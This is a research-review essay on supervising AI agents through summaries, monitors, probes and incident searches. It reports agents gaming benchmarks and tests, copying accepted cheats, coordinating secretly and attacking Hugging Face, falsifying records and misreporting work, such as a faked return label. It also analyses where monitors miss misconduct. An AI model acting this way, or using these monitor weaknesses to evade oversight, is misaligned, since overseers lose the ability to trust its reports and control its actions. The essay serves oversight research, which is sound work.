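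Usage summaries were harder to assess because their conclusions are broader. Reviewers read the usage summary first. If they agreed that it indicated a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues found the summaries highly reliable in practice. But this procedure is much better at finding false alarms than omissions, because reviewers had no reason to open the original interactions when a usage summary left out the harm.

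### Detection rates on CUAHarm

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured detection directly in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. Their benchmark, CUAHarm, includes 52 malicious computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or deleting system logs. Agents attempt each task in an isolated environment, normally in at most 15 steps. A monitor judges each step, and a task counts as detected if the monitor flags at least one step.

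In the current version of the study, monitors caught 77% of the malicious tasks on average, and hierarchical summarisation improved detection by up to 13%. An earlier version, with fewer and older models, reported 72% and an improvement of at most 4%. That 4% is two more tasks out of 52, so it could easily be due to chance.

These results measure something different from Anthropic's much higher 96% and 98%. Anthropic's staff judged whether a summary matched the interaction, while the monitors in CUAHarm had to recognise that a task was malicious. A reader can miss that a task is malicious even when the summary is accurate. In one task, an agent copied a user's pictures into an upload folder. A monitor that saw only the commands took this for ordinary file management. A monitor that also saw the agent's reasoning flagged it, because the reasoning mentioned that the transfer had to be stealthy.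 A faithful summary of the commands would probably have led to the same mistake.

CUAHarm is also a limited test of hierarchical summarisation, because the method is designed to find patterns across many interactions and each task in the benchmark is one short episode. A small improvement on CUAHarm is therefore weak evidence of how well the method finds click farms.

Neither study gives a detection rate that the payments company could rely on. Tian and colleagues counted only how many malicious tasks the monitors caught, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. They wrote harmless versions of the tasks but used them to study why agents refuse requests, not to measure false alarms. Anthropic did not publish what share of harmful users its system found.

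When the CUAHarm monitors could read the agent's reasoning, they could also read the task instruction, and many instructions openly state a malicious purpose. A payments monitor would not have this help, because the payments company tells its sub-policy to pay suppliers, which would not alert anyone. Without the reasoning and the instruction, one monitor's detection rate for one agent fell from 75.0% to 63.9%, although the second figure excludes tasks the agent refused before taking any action.

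### Hodoscope

Both of these approaches depend on a model to recognise misconduct, and it may miss a kind it hasn't seen before. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes an agent on a coding benchmark that used "git log", which lists past changes to a project, to find the official solution and copy it. Claude Opus 4.6 judged this a routine step in an investigation, and recognised the problem only after Zhong and colleagues described the exploit to it.

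Their tool, Hodoscope, therefore uses summaries to find unusual behaviour and leaves a person to judge it. A model reduces each action to two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why it probably did it. A command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file / For inspecting surrounding logic". The prompt instructs the model to omit file names, library names and output content, but to state when an action failed.

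The tool then places the summaries on a map, with similar ones close together, and compares groups of runs, such as one model's runs with those of other models. For a group g and a point p on the map, it calculates

Δ(p) = density of g's actions at p − average density of the other groups' actions at p

A high value means that group g often does something the others rarely do, and a reviewer looks there first.

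On the Commit0 coding benchmark, this comparison drew attention to a group of commands that MiniMax-M2.5 used to read old versions of the code, which contained the answers. After the maintainers removed the old versions, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

Zhong and colleagues also ran the tool on both the summaries and the original text in three benchmarks. They recorded how many actions a reviewer would have to examine, on average, to reach the first confirmed case of misconduct.

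| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hodoscope with summaries | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope with original text | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Summaries did better on all three, and on SWE-bench the original text was no better than a random order. This is probably because the original text is full of project-specific names, so the map groups actions by project instead of by behaviour. But the test measured how soon a reviewer finds one example, not how much misconduct the reviewer would miss.

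Hodoscope removes the details that would reveal a split bill. Every invoice would become something like "Entered a supplier invoice / For paying an outstanding bill", with no supplier or amount. If the sub-policy had used a calculator to divide the bill, that action might stand out against agents that never do this. The format therefore exposes misconduct that involves an unusual kind of action, but hides misconduct in which an ordinary action has the wrong content, such as a payment to a forged bank account. It also hides the order of events, because a payment released before the manager signs looks the same as one released afterwards.

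The second line of each summary is a guess about the agent's motive. For the git log command, a summariser might write "For understanding past changes", which would sound innocent but be wrong. Hodoscope can still find the command because it relies only on differences between groups, but a supervisor that treated the same two lines as a report would be misled.

Relying on differences is also a limitation. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misconduct stands out less if every group engages in it, and that very rare misconduct may not form a visible group on the map. In the payments case, every copy of the sub-policy would have learned in training to split bills, so the company would need to compare those copies with agents trained differently.

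### Overload and omission

The git log case suggests that a monitor should know what to look for. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measured how much this knowledge helps. In Xu's test, an assistant serves several customers, and one of them asks for a personal detail such as a delivery address. In faulty runs, the assistant gives that customer someone else's detail.

Xu controlled how visible the leak was. At one extreme, the wrong value was as plausible as the right one, so no monitor that read a single record could do better than chance. At the other, the value was obviously of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as an address. A 20-line program caught every one of these leaks without a false alarm, but nine language models averaged only 60.9%, where guessing gives 50%. In a related test, telling the models to check whether the value suited the question raised their average from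 58.9% to 83.8%. Several of these models are old, and current ones may need less help.

These scores are *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty runs that a monitor flags and the share of clean runs that it approves. For any monitor that reads one record,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

where TV, the *total variation distance*, measures how different the records of faulty and clean runs are. It is 0 if the two kinds of run produce the same records equally often, and 1 if no record could come from both. A summary adds no evidence, so it can't raise the best possible score, but it may help a monitor that falls far short of that score on the full record.

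Giving a monitor examples of cheating can also make it detect less. Zhong and colleagues added six examples to the instructions of several monitors, then measured how much cheating each one caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%. GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 36.3% to 43.7%, but the rate for GPT-5.4-mini with high reasoning fell from 86.0% to 58.0%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have led the stronger monitor to focus on particular patterns.

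Xu also studied leaks that can't be detected from a single record. They can be found by running the same request again with the other customer's data changed and comparing the two responses. Comparing only the detail the customer had asked for caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but missed 98.6% of leaks elsewhere in the response. Comparing the whole response caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean runs, because the assistant rarely uses the same wording twice and the comparison picked up these harmless differences.

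Xu derived a condition for when it helps to add another item to the comparison. If the monitor flags any difference, and the items vary independently, adding an item raises balanced accuracy when

p × (1 − q) / q > P

where p is the share of leaks that appear in the new item, q is the chance that the item changes harmlessly between runs, and P is the share of leaks that appear in the items already compared. Suppose the existing items cover 80% of leaks and a new one would cover another 10%. It is worth adding only if it changes harmlessly in fewer than about 11% of runs.

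By this test, the number of bills is a good item to add to the payments summary, because in an honest run it always matches the number of invoices.

Asking a monitor to support its verdict with evidence involves a similar trade-off. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports that monitors that had to give evidence missed fewer violations of safety rules and permissions but raised many more false alarms. The requirement helped little with sycophancy and bias, which may be spread through a record instead of appearing in one passage that a monitor can quote. The citations in Anthropic's usage summaries may have the same weakness.

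### Long records

A monitor that reads everything may also overlook plainly visible evidence. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger found that leading models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless work came first. They also found that monitors did worst when the action was in the middle of a long record. Regular reminders and checks at several points helped only partly.

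Whether a summary would do better depends on how much evidence it keeps. Let u be the share of faults whose evidence survives in the summary, and let d be the monitor's detection rate on a short text and D its rate on the full record. If false alarms are equally common either way, the summary is better when

u × d > D

Suppose a monitor misses 2% of faults in short texts. If it misses twice as many in long records (4%), a summary is worth using only if it keeps the evidence of about 98% of faults. If it misses 30 times as many (60%), the summary only needs to keep the evidence of about 41%.

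### The attention tax and the handoff tax

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, analyse the same trade-off for agents that carry out a task. They compare one agent that keeps its whole history with a chain of agents, each of which starts from its predecessor's summary. The chance that a step fails, ε, depends on c, the number of tokens the agent has in its context. Anchan and Sen measure the loss at each step as

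g(c) = −log(1 − ε(c))

so that the losses of successive steps add up. The *attention tax* is the extra loss a single agent suffers at step t because its context has grown:

aₜ = g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k)

Here c₀ is the length of the task description, k is the number of tokens each step adds, and s is the length of a summary. The *handoff tax*, h, is the loss from starting with a summary instead of the full history, excluding the effect of length. It is measured by running the same steps from both starting points and correcting for the loss caused by the longer text.

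If each agent performs one step, a task of L steps has L − 1 handoffs, and the chain does better when

a₂ + a₃ + … + a_L > (L − 1) × h

If accuracy doesn't fall as the context grows, there is no attention tax and handoffs never help. If the loss rises by a constant λ per token, the chain does better when

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

With the illustrative values k = 400, s = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02, the right-hand side is 21.5, so the chain is better for 22 or more steps.

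Anchan and Sen tested the model by having gpt-oss-20b, a small open language model, keep a running balance over a list of transactions. Some transactions released or reversed an earlier one and identified it only by number. In the chain, a new agent took over after every five transactions and received a note of at most about 300 tokens.

| Transactions | Correct final balance, single agent | Correct final balance, chain |
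|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens in its context to 71% with more than 36,000. The measured handoff tax was small, at 0.036, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Other models may behave differently. *The Memory Trap* (2026) examined unsafe actions instead, and found that whether agents acted more safely with notes or with full transcripts varied by model.

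Yibo Liu found the opposite with the text games, where a single agent did better than a chain of agents passing notes. What the note writers knew can explain the difference. Liu's agents had to work out which observations mattered, so their notes left out important ones and the handoff tax was high. Anchan and Sen told each agent to record the balance, any amounts still on hold and the last twelve transactions, which was nearly everything the next agent needed.

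A supervisor looking for misconduct is usually closer to the position of Liu's agents, because nobody has given the summariser a complete list of the evidence that will matter. The model also scores only whether the task succeeds. Paying all three bills in twelve parts would count as a success if every amount were correct, and a note that kept the balance exact could leave out the number of bills. The model does not distinguish missed faults from false alarms either, though the two can have very different consequences.

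The model also applies the same handoff tax at every boundary, but how much evidence a supervisor loses depends on the fault. One summary can keep nearly all the evidence of a click farm and none of the evidence of a split bill. If it leaves out the number of bills and anything else that would reveal the splitting, u is zero for that fault, and a monitor that reads the full record does better even if it misses 60% of split bills.

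## What happens when people and companies rely on partial views in practice?

Software developers were among the first to supervise AI agents in their daily work. A developer can read everything an agent wrote, which uses up much of the time the agent saved, or judge the work from something shorter.

### How developers check coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. The researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft. Thirteen of the 17 developers had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents daily. The interviewer asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work, and let them explain what oversight meant to them.

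Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. They usually noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer had found that correcting an agent halfway didn't get it back on track, so they would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers watched so little because they had divided the work into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly.

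When the agent had finished, many developers treated its plan as an accurate account of what it had done. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and they skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd. In areas they didn't know, they tended to trust the agent. One developer had released a feature in a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit", but they admitted that they were no judge of the language, so they couldn't evaluate the code even with the full record.

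Developers also checked code more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these habits are "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations". Agents produce too much code for anyone to read closely, and each correction means another full review, because the agent may have changed other parts. On this view, much research on oversight requires more attention than people can sustain, and developers reasonably settle for good-enough supervision.

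The two researchers who did the final analysis at first disagreed about the developers' habits. One saw them as risky shortcuts and the other as ways of coping. They settled the disagreement by going back to the developers' reasons for using them. Those reasons explain why developers take shortcuts, but the study didn't measure how many faults get through. A developer may have no practical alternative to a shortcut that misses most faults. Dhanorkar and colleagues leave open which shortcuts are worth keeping.

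The plan is probably the weakest substitute for the full record. The agent and the developer write it before the work begins, so it doesn't show where the work later departed from it. One developer in the study had seen agents make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one.

Tests are better evidence because they examine the finished code, but they detect only the faults they cover. For example, a test that no invoice exceeds $5,000 still passes if the sub-policy splits a larger bill into smaller ones. Another developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests captured everything the designer wanted. That is true, because such tests would be a sufficient statistic for the faults that matter, but somebody would have to foresee all of those faults to write them.

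A third developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and was more confident when their answers were similar. How much this helps depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so at most 1.2% of matching answers are wrong. If they always make the same errors, they always agree, and 10% of matching answers are wrong. Models trained on similar text are probably somewhere in between.

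People may also trust an agent because it did well in earlier tests. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them that hold less well for agents. For example, an agent that keeps a memory is a different system a week later, and components that work separately may fail together. Test results can therefore satisfy an official requirement without showing how the system will behave in use. The paper adds that having a human operator doesn't guarantee oversight, partly because delegation between agents leaves the operator less time to intervene.

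This objection is weaker against testing code, which doesn't change after the agent writes it, than against trusting the agent's next piece of work because the last fifty passed. It also allows narrower claims, such as that a system behaves acceptably under stated conditions. Richard and colleagues didn't assess how well operators supervise agents, so their argument gives reasons for doubt but no failure rate.

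### Judging a monitoring system from a published account

Outsiders usually have to rely on what an AI company publishes to judge how well it monitors its own models. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* in high-stakes settings as low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic had called this risk very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new rating was based partly on the claim that safeguards would probably mitigate harm from several kinds of misalignment, and an appendix described how Anthropic monitors its internal use of the models.

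Three researchers at METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training were good. They described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

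A simplified calculation shows why their agreement says little in favour of the monitoring. Suppose the risk is

risk = a × c × m

where a is the chance that a model attempts something catastrophic, c is the chance that it is capable of succeeding if nobody intervenes, and m is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. If c is 1 in 10,000, the risk can't exceed 1 in 10,000 even if the safeguards never work. If later models raise c to 1 in 2, the risk depends almost entirely on the other two factors. A company can therefore be right that its risk is low while its monitoring is poor, and nobody would learn this from the overall rating until the models became more capable.

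Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. These examples led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, such as security, but a reader who assumed they resembled the published examples would have judged the monitoring too favourably. One case can't show that redactions usually make a company look better, though a company has more reason to publish its successes than its failures.

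The reviewers also had only a partial view. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal report, so they judged the monitoring from a fuller description of it. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions during the publication process.

METR had much more access for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data as well as the private version of the report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This review covered a different risk, AI that speeds up AI research, so it doesn't show what the October reviewers would have concluded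 with the same access.

A description of a safeguard may also leave out how much activity the safeguard covers. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. As The Next Web reported, the classifiers didn't run on 133 million contractor chats until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this gap itself in the same *Risk Report*. Before that disclosure, an outsider could have read an accurate description of the classifiers and wrongly assumed they were always on.

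Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' safety claims are currently too high-level to verify or disprove. An outsider could not test the claim that "harm is likely to be mitigated", for example, but could test a statement that monitors read 95% of sessions, caught 80% of planted misconduct and alerted a person within an hour. Cotra, who helps run outside investigations for METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can also judge the evaluators. Some evidence would still have to stay private, and published details of a monitor's weaknesses could help someone evade it.

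### What agents do together

A company that watches each agent separately can miss what the agents do as a group. Suppose the payments company runs four copies of its sub-policy, and each copy reports the supplier and amount of every payment. In one week, the copies honestly pay twelve suppliers $4,500 each, with three suppliers per copy. In another, they dishonestly split three $18,000 bills so that each copy pays $4,500 of every bill. In both weeks, each copy reports three $4,500 payments to three different suppliers. Only someone who compares the four reports from the second week would see that they all list the same suppliers.

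Something similar happened on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

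The agents' written reasoning mentioned the message board openly, so a monitor reading one agent's full record could have discovered the contact. It couldn't have seen how many agents were involved or how they divided the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which might look like an ordinary failure in a summary of one agent's results.

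Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 controlled experiments with 20,111 agents to study how misconduct spreads between agents. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade them to write code aimed at particular tests, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code aimed at the faulty test in order to pass it.

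In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. A program labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Vaid often planted a cheat in this record and then changed one thing at a time. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
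|---|---:|
| Nothing from teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But a company that tested this model in isolation would have expected about one agent in fourteen to cheat, whereas nearly all of them cheated after seeing a cheat accepted.

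The AI reviewer approved only 1 of the 172 cheats it read, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Oversight is meaningful only if it changes what happens, and here the rejected code remained available to the next agent. Vaid didn't test whether removing the code would have stopped the spread.

Judging by the labels, agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. In support of this, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when merely told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and weren't told this. But the record also gave agents a method that worked, which would explain why so many copied cheats that weren't presented as accepted. Both explanations are probably partly right.

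In Vaid's problems, the code that cheated passed every visible test, while honest solutions failed. A developer who looked only at the test results would have accepted the cheating code, and the "accepted" label would have encouraged other agents to copy it.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code from six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated reached only 12%.

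The spread had limits, as all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The handoff therefore seems to have lost most of the bad influence, just as other handoffs lose useful warnings.

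Behavior also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

Vaid's percentages don't estimate how often cheating spreads in ordinary work, because honest agents could never pass in these experiments and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But tasks that can't be completed honestly do occur. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had unintentionally given impossible tasks to most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat.

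### What case reports can show about frequency

The Hugging Face incident proves that supposedly isolated agents can coordinate on a large scale before anyone stops them. It can't show how often this happens. The rate at which oversight fails is

failure rate = faults missed / (faults missed + faults caught in time)

and published cases are a poor guide to both numbers. Nobody can report a fault that nobody has found, so the count of missed faults is too low. Companies also have little reason to publish the routine faults that their monitors caught in time, so that count is too low as well. The resulting rate could be wrong in either direction.

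Some reports do include a total. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The figure applies only to this test, which had internet access on and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. It also doesn't measure how often a supervisor would have missed these actions.

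A wider search may find more cases, but its results still depend on what it can detect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the omission while assembling material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

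Finding all four again is some evidence that the second search worked. But if a search catches only half of all such incidents, it still has a chance of

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

of finding any particular four. The result therefore makes it fairly unlikely that the search misses more than half, but doesn't rule out that it misses a quarter. Even this assumes that the known incidents were no easier to find than unknown ones. A kind of incident that Claude doesn't recognise would be missing from the results however many transcripts Anthropic searched.

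The investigators of the Hugging Face incident also depended on summaries. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days on OpenAI's premises, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), these agents repeatedly left out evidence and were too confident, and major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record. The main findings are probably sound, because the messages themselves survive in large numbers, but finer details are less certain.

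METR has proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Logs would make it easier to compare companies and to see which faults recur. But incident counts would be hard to interpret as failure rates, because a company that improves its monitoring may log more incidents even if its agents behave no worse. And if the payments supervisor never notices a split bill, the company's log will look the same as the log of a company whose agents never split bills.

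## Which designs make up for the missing view?

A company that can't rely on its summaries can improve them, give the supervisor another source of information, or limit what a sub-policy can do unsupervised. The payments case is a hard test for all three designs because every payment looks ordinary and the sub-policy splits bills automatically.

### Status signals and replay

The process-state buffers that Laird and colleagues proposed can report success or failure, but also confidence, surprise, part of an answer, or a *feeling of knowing*, the sense that an answer exists although it hasn't come to mind. In one example, an agent playing Wordle retrieves the word "tripe", and a buffer marks the word as uncommon. The agent finds no specific memory of seeing it in the game, but another buffer marks it as very familiar. An uncommon word that feels familiar has probably been a past answer, so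 the agent discards it, which neither signal alone would have justified.

After a bill is split, the buffers would probably show success, high confidence and no surprise. The supervisor could still replay the week from episodic memory and see that an $18,000 bill had become four entries, but no signal would prompt it to look.

A more promising part of the proposal is that working memory would also hold imagined situations, marked so that the agent doesn't mistake them for real ones. The agent's ordinary skills would apply to them, so a supervisor could test the sub-policy without reading it, by imagining a $30,000 bill arriving and seeing what the sub-policy does with it. A software company could do much the same by giving a copy of the sub-policy a fake bill.

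Laird and colleagues offer worked examples but no experiment. The closest test is in *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (dos Santos and Oliveira, 2026), which added an episodic memory and a set of checks to an agent that performs simple science tasks in a text world. The checks removed impossible actions just before the agent took them, and called a critic when the agent got stuck. Memory alone raised the success rate from 24% to 27%, the checks alone to 41%, and both together to 43%. Raising the limit on critic calls from three to six lowered the average score from 64 to 53.

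These figures measure task success, not oversight. The memory kept an episode only after a notable step, such as a success, some progress or an invalid action, so it would have stored a split bill as a success.

### Required fields and independent reports

A designer can also require a summary to include certain facts. *DENSE* (2026) does this for summaries that help an agent repeat a task. One field lists what must happen before an irreversible step, and another lists failed attempts. The summariser may record a value only if a later step verified it, and it must keep any check that supports the result. This resembles the four fields of a stop condition, which prevented forbidden actions when researchers restored them to damaged handoffs.

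In the payments case, the field for order could state that the manager signs before the money leaves. The field for failed attempts might reveal even more. If the sub-policy had first entered the whole bill and been asked for a signature, the summary would show that it then avoided the request. But a sub-policy that routinely splits bills would skip that first attempt, so this field would not reveal the splitting. A field for the number of bills received would reveal it every time and add only a few words. Unlike free text, a field also makes an omission visible, because the field is blank.

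A field is still only as accurate as the agent that fills it in. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) compared agents' reports with records of their actions in 477 everyday tasks, such as returning goods or sending payments. Each task included some pressure, such as a limit on searches or a notice from someone in authority. Among runs with a clear verdict, Gemini 3.1 Pro misled the user in 25%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 15%, GPT-6 Astra in 1.7% and Claude Opus 5 in none. In one run, an agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, and reported that it had sent the printable label. This run scored higher for task completion than one in which the agent admitted the problem.

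The tasks tempted agents to mislead, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work, but they are a good reason not to let an agent write its own report. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a separate summariser reads the subagent's execution trace and the original task, then lists what the subagent completed and what remains. Writing from the full record also recovered most of the lost learning in the text games described earlier.

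For the split bills, the result depends on how the company worded the task. If it wrote "pay these three bills, with a signature for each one above $5,000", the summariser can detect that three signatures are missing. If it wrote "pay the suppliers", the task is complete once the bills are paid. The company also pays for another model to read the whole record, and the supervisor still gets no information about the procedure beyond what the record shows.

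### Opening the full record

A company can let the supervisor open the evidence behind a report instead of adding more to the report. The subagents in *Insights Generator* (2026) return compact summaries and save their full evidence in a file that the orchestrator can open. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) adds a level between the summary and the evidence, so a reader can go from an overview to a report on one task and then to the original messages.

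It is hard for the supervisor to know when to open the record. In the earlier inspection example, 124 of the 200 faulty runs had clean summaries. A supervisor that opens the record only after a warning in the summary will miss all 124. It needs some other reason to look, such as an outside complaint or random selection.

A supervisor that does open the record may still miss the evidence. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 100 real coding sessions in which a user later objected to a decision the agent had made. The monitors saw only what came before the objection and had to identify the decision and its evidence. Averaged over three models, monitors reading the original record found at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest sessions and 42% of the longest.

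Sun, Yan and colleagues then used a program to reorganise the record before the monitor read it. The program gives each piece of evidence an identifier and a link to its source, connects each request with the resulting actions and responses, and groups them by task. It doesn't use a language model, so it can't invent a connection as a summariser might. This raised the figure for the longest sessions to 53%, and all eight models they tested found evidence more often.

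The reorganised view didn't always help models explain the evidence they found. In another experiment, the researchers changed five behaviours in a program so that its existing tests still passed. The view raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for finding the changed code from 0.43 to 0.57, but its score for explaining the change stayed at 0.60.

That test is similar to the payments case, where every invoice passes the $5,000 test but the company's rule no longer works. A view that connects each bill with its payments would make the splitting obvious, but one that groups payments by week would hide it if the sub-policy paid one part per week.

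People need a shorter selection than a program does. *HANSEL* (2026) uses a language model to pick out the web pages that support an agent's result and shows them to the user. The user can check the original pages instead of descriptions of them, but can't see pages the model didn't select.

### Alarms that skip layers

A warning that passes through several layers can weaken at each one. If three layers each pass on 80% of serious warnings, only about 51% reach the top. The management theorist Stafford Beer proposed an *algedonic channel*, named after the Greek words for pain and pleasure, which carries urgent signals past the hierarchy to someone with the authority to act. Telukunta and colleagues revived the idea for AI agents in 2026. In their version, severe alerts skip the usual levels of escalation and page the accountable executive.

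The channel can deliver an alarm, but something still has to detect the fault, and a sub-policy that doesn't classify splitting as a fault won't raise an alarm about it. In the payments company, a small program could count the bills in the inbox and the invoices in the ledger, then page the finance director whenever the numbers differ. It would catch the first split bill even if every summary looked clean. It would stop the payment only if the page arrived before the money left, or if the program could also hold payments.

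The executive learns when a particular condition has occurred, but learns nothing about faults for which nobody wrote a condition. The main drawback is false alarms. At 4,000 payments a week, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% produces 20 unnecessary alerts, and an executive who receives that many will probably start to ignore them.

Telukunta and colleagues illustrate the channel with an imagined incident but do not test it. In the incident, one agent mistakes a harmless login problem for a stolen password and writes this into a shared store. Other agents then lock accounts, and staff receive thousands of separate tickets with the same cause. An alarm on the number of lockouts would reveal the common problem sooner than the tickets would.

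### Detectors that read activations

A model's activations offer another way around the report. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads them while the model works. The simplest kind calculates

score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network contains, and later turned them into safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind both now use a probe as the first stage of a larger system, because it costs far less than having a language model read everything.

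*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result. Its detector uses information from earlier in the conversation and gives a new score after every token. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. Running it on one extra graphics processor reduced the main model's output by only 0.6%. Training was more demanding, requiring over a million labelled passages.

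A detector this fast can stop a request as well as warn about it. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that can do so before the model produces its next token. The company has to decide in advance whether the request continues or stops if the detector takes too long.

Other results are weaker, partly because researchers often report a detector's *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. This measure makes detectors look better than they would be in use. In Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents*, probes had AUROCs above 0.99 on models deliberately trained to misbehave. But a company has to choose a threshold score for flagging cases, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that any threshold will catch many bad cases without raising too many false alarms.

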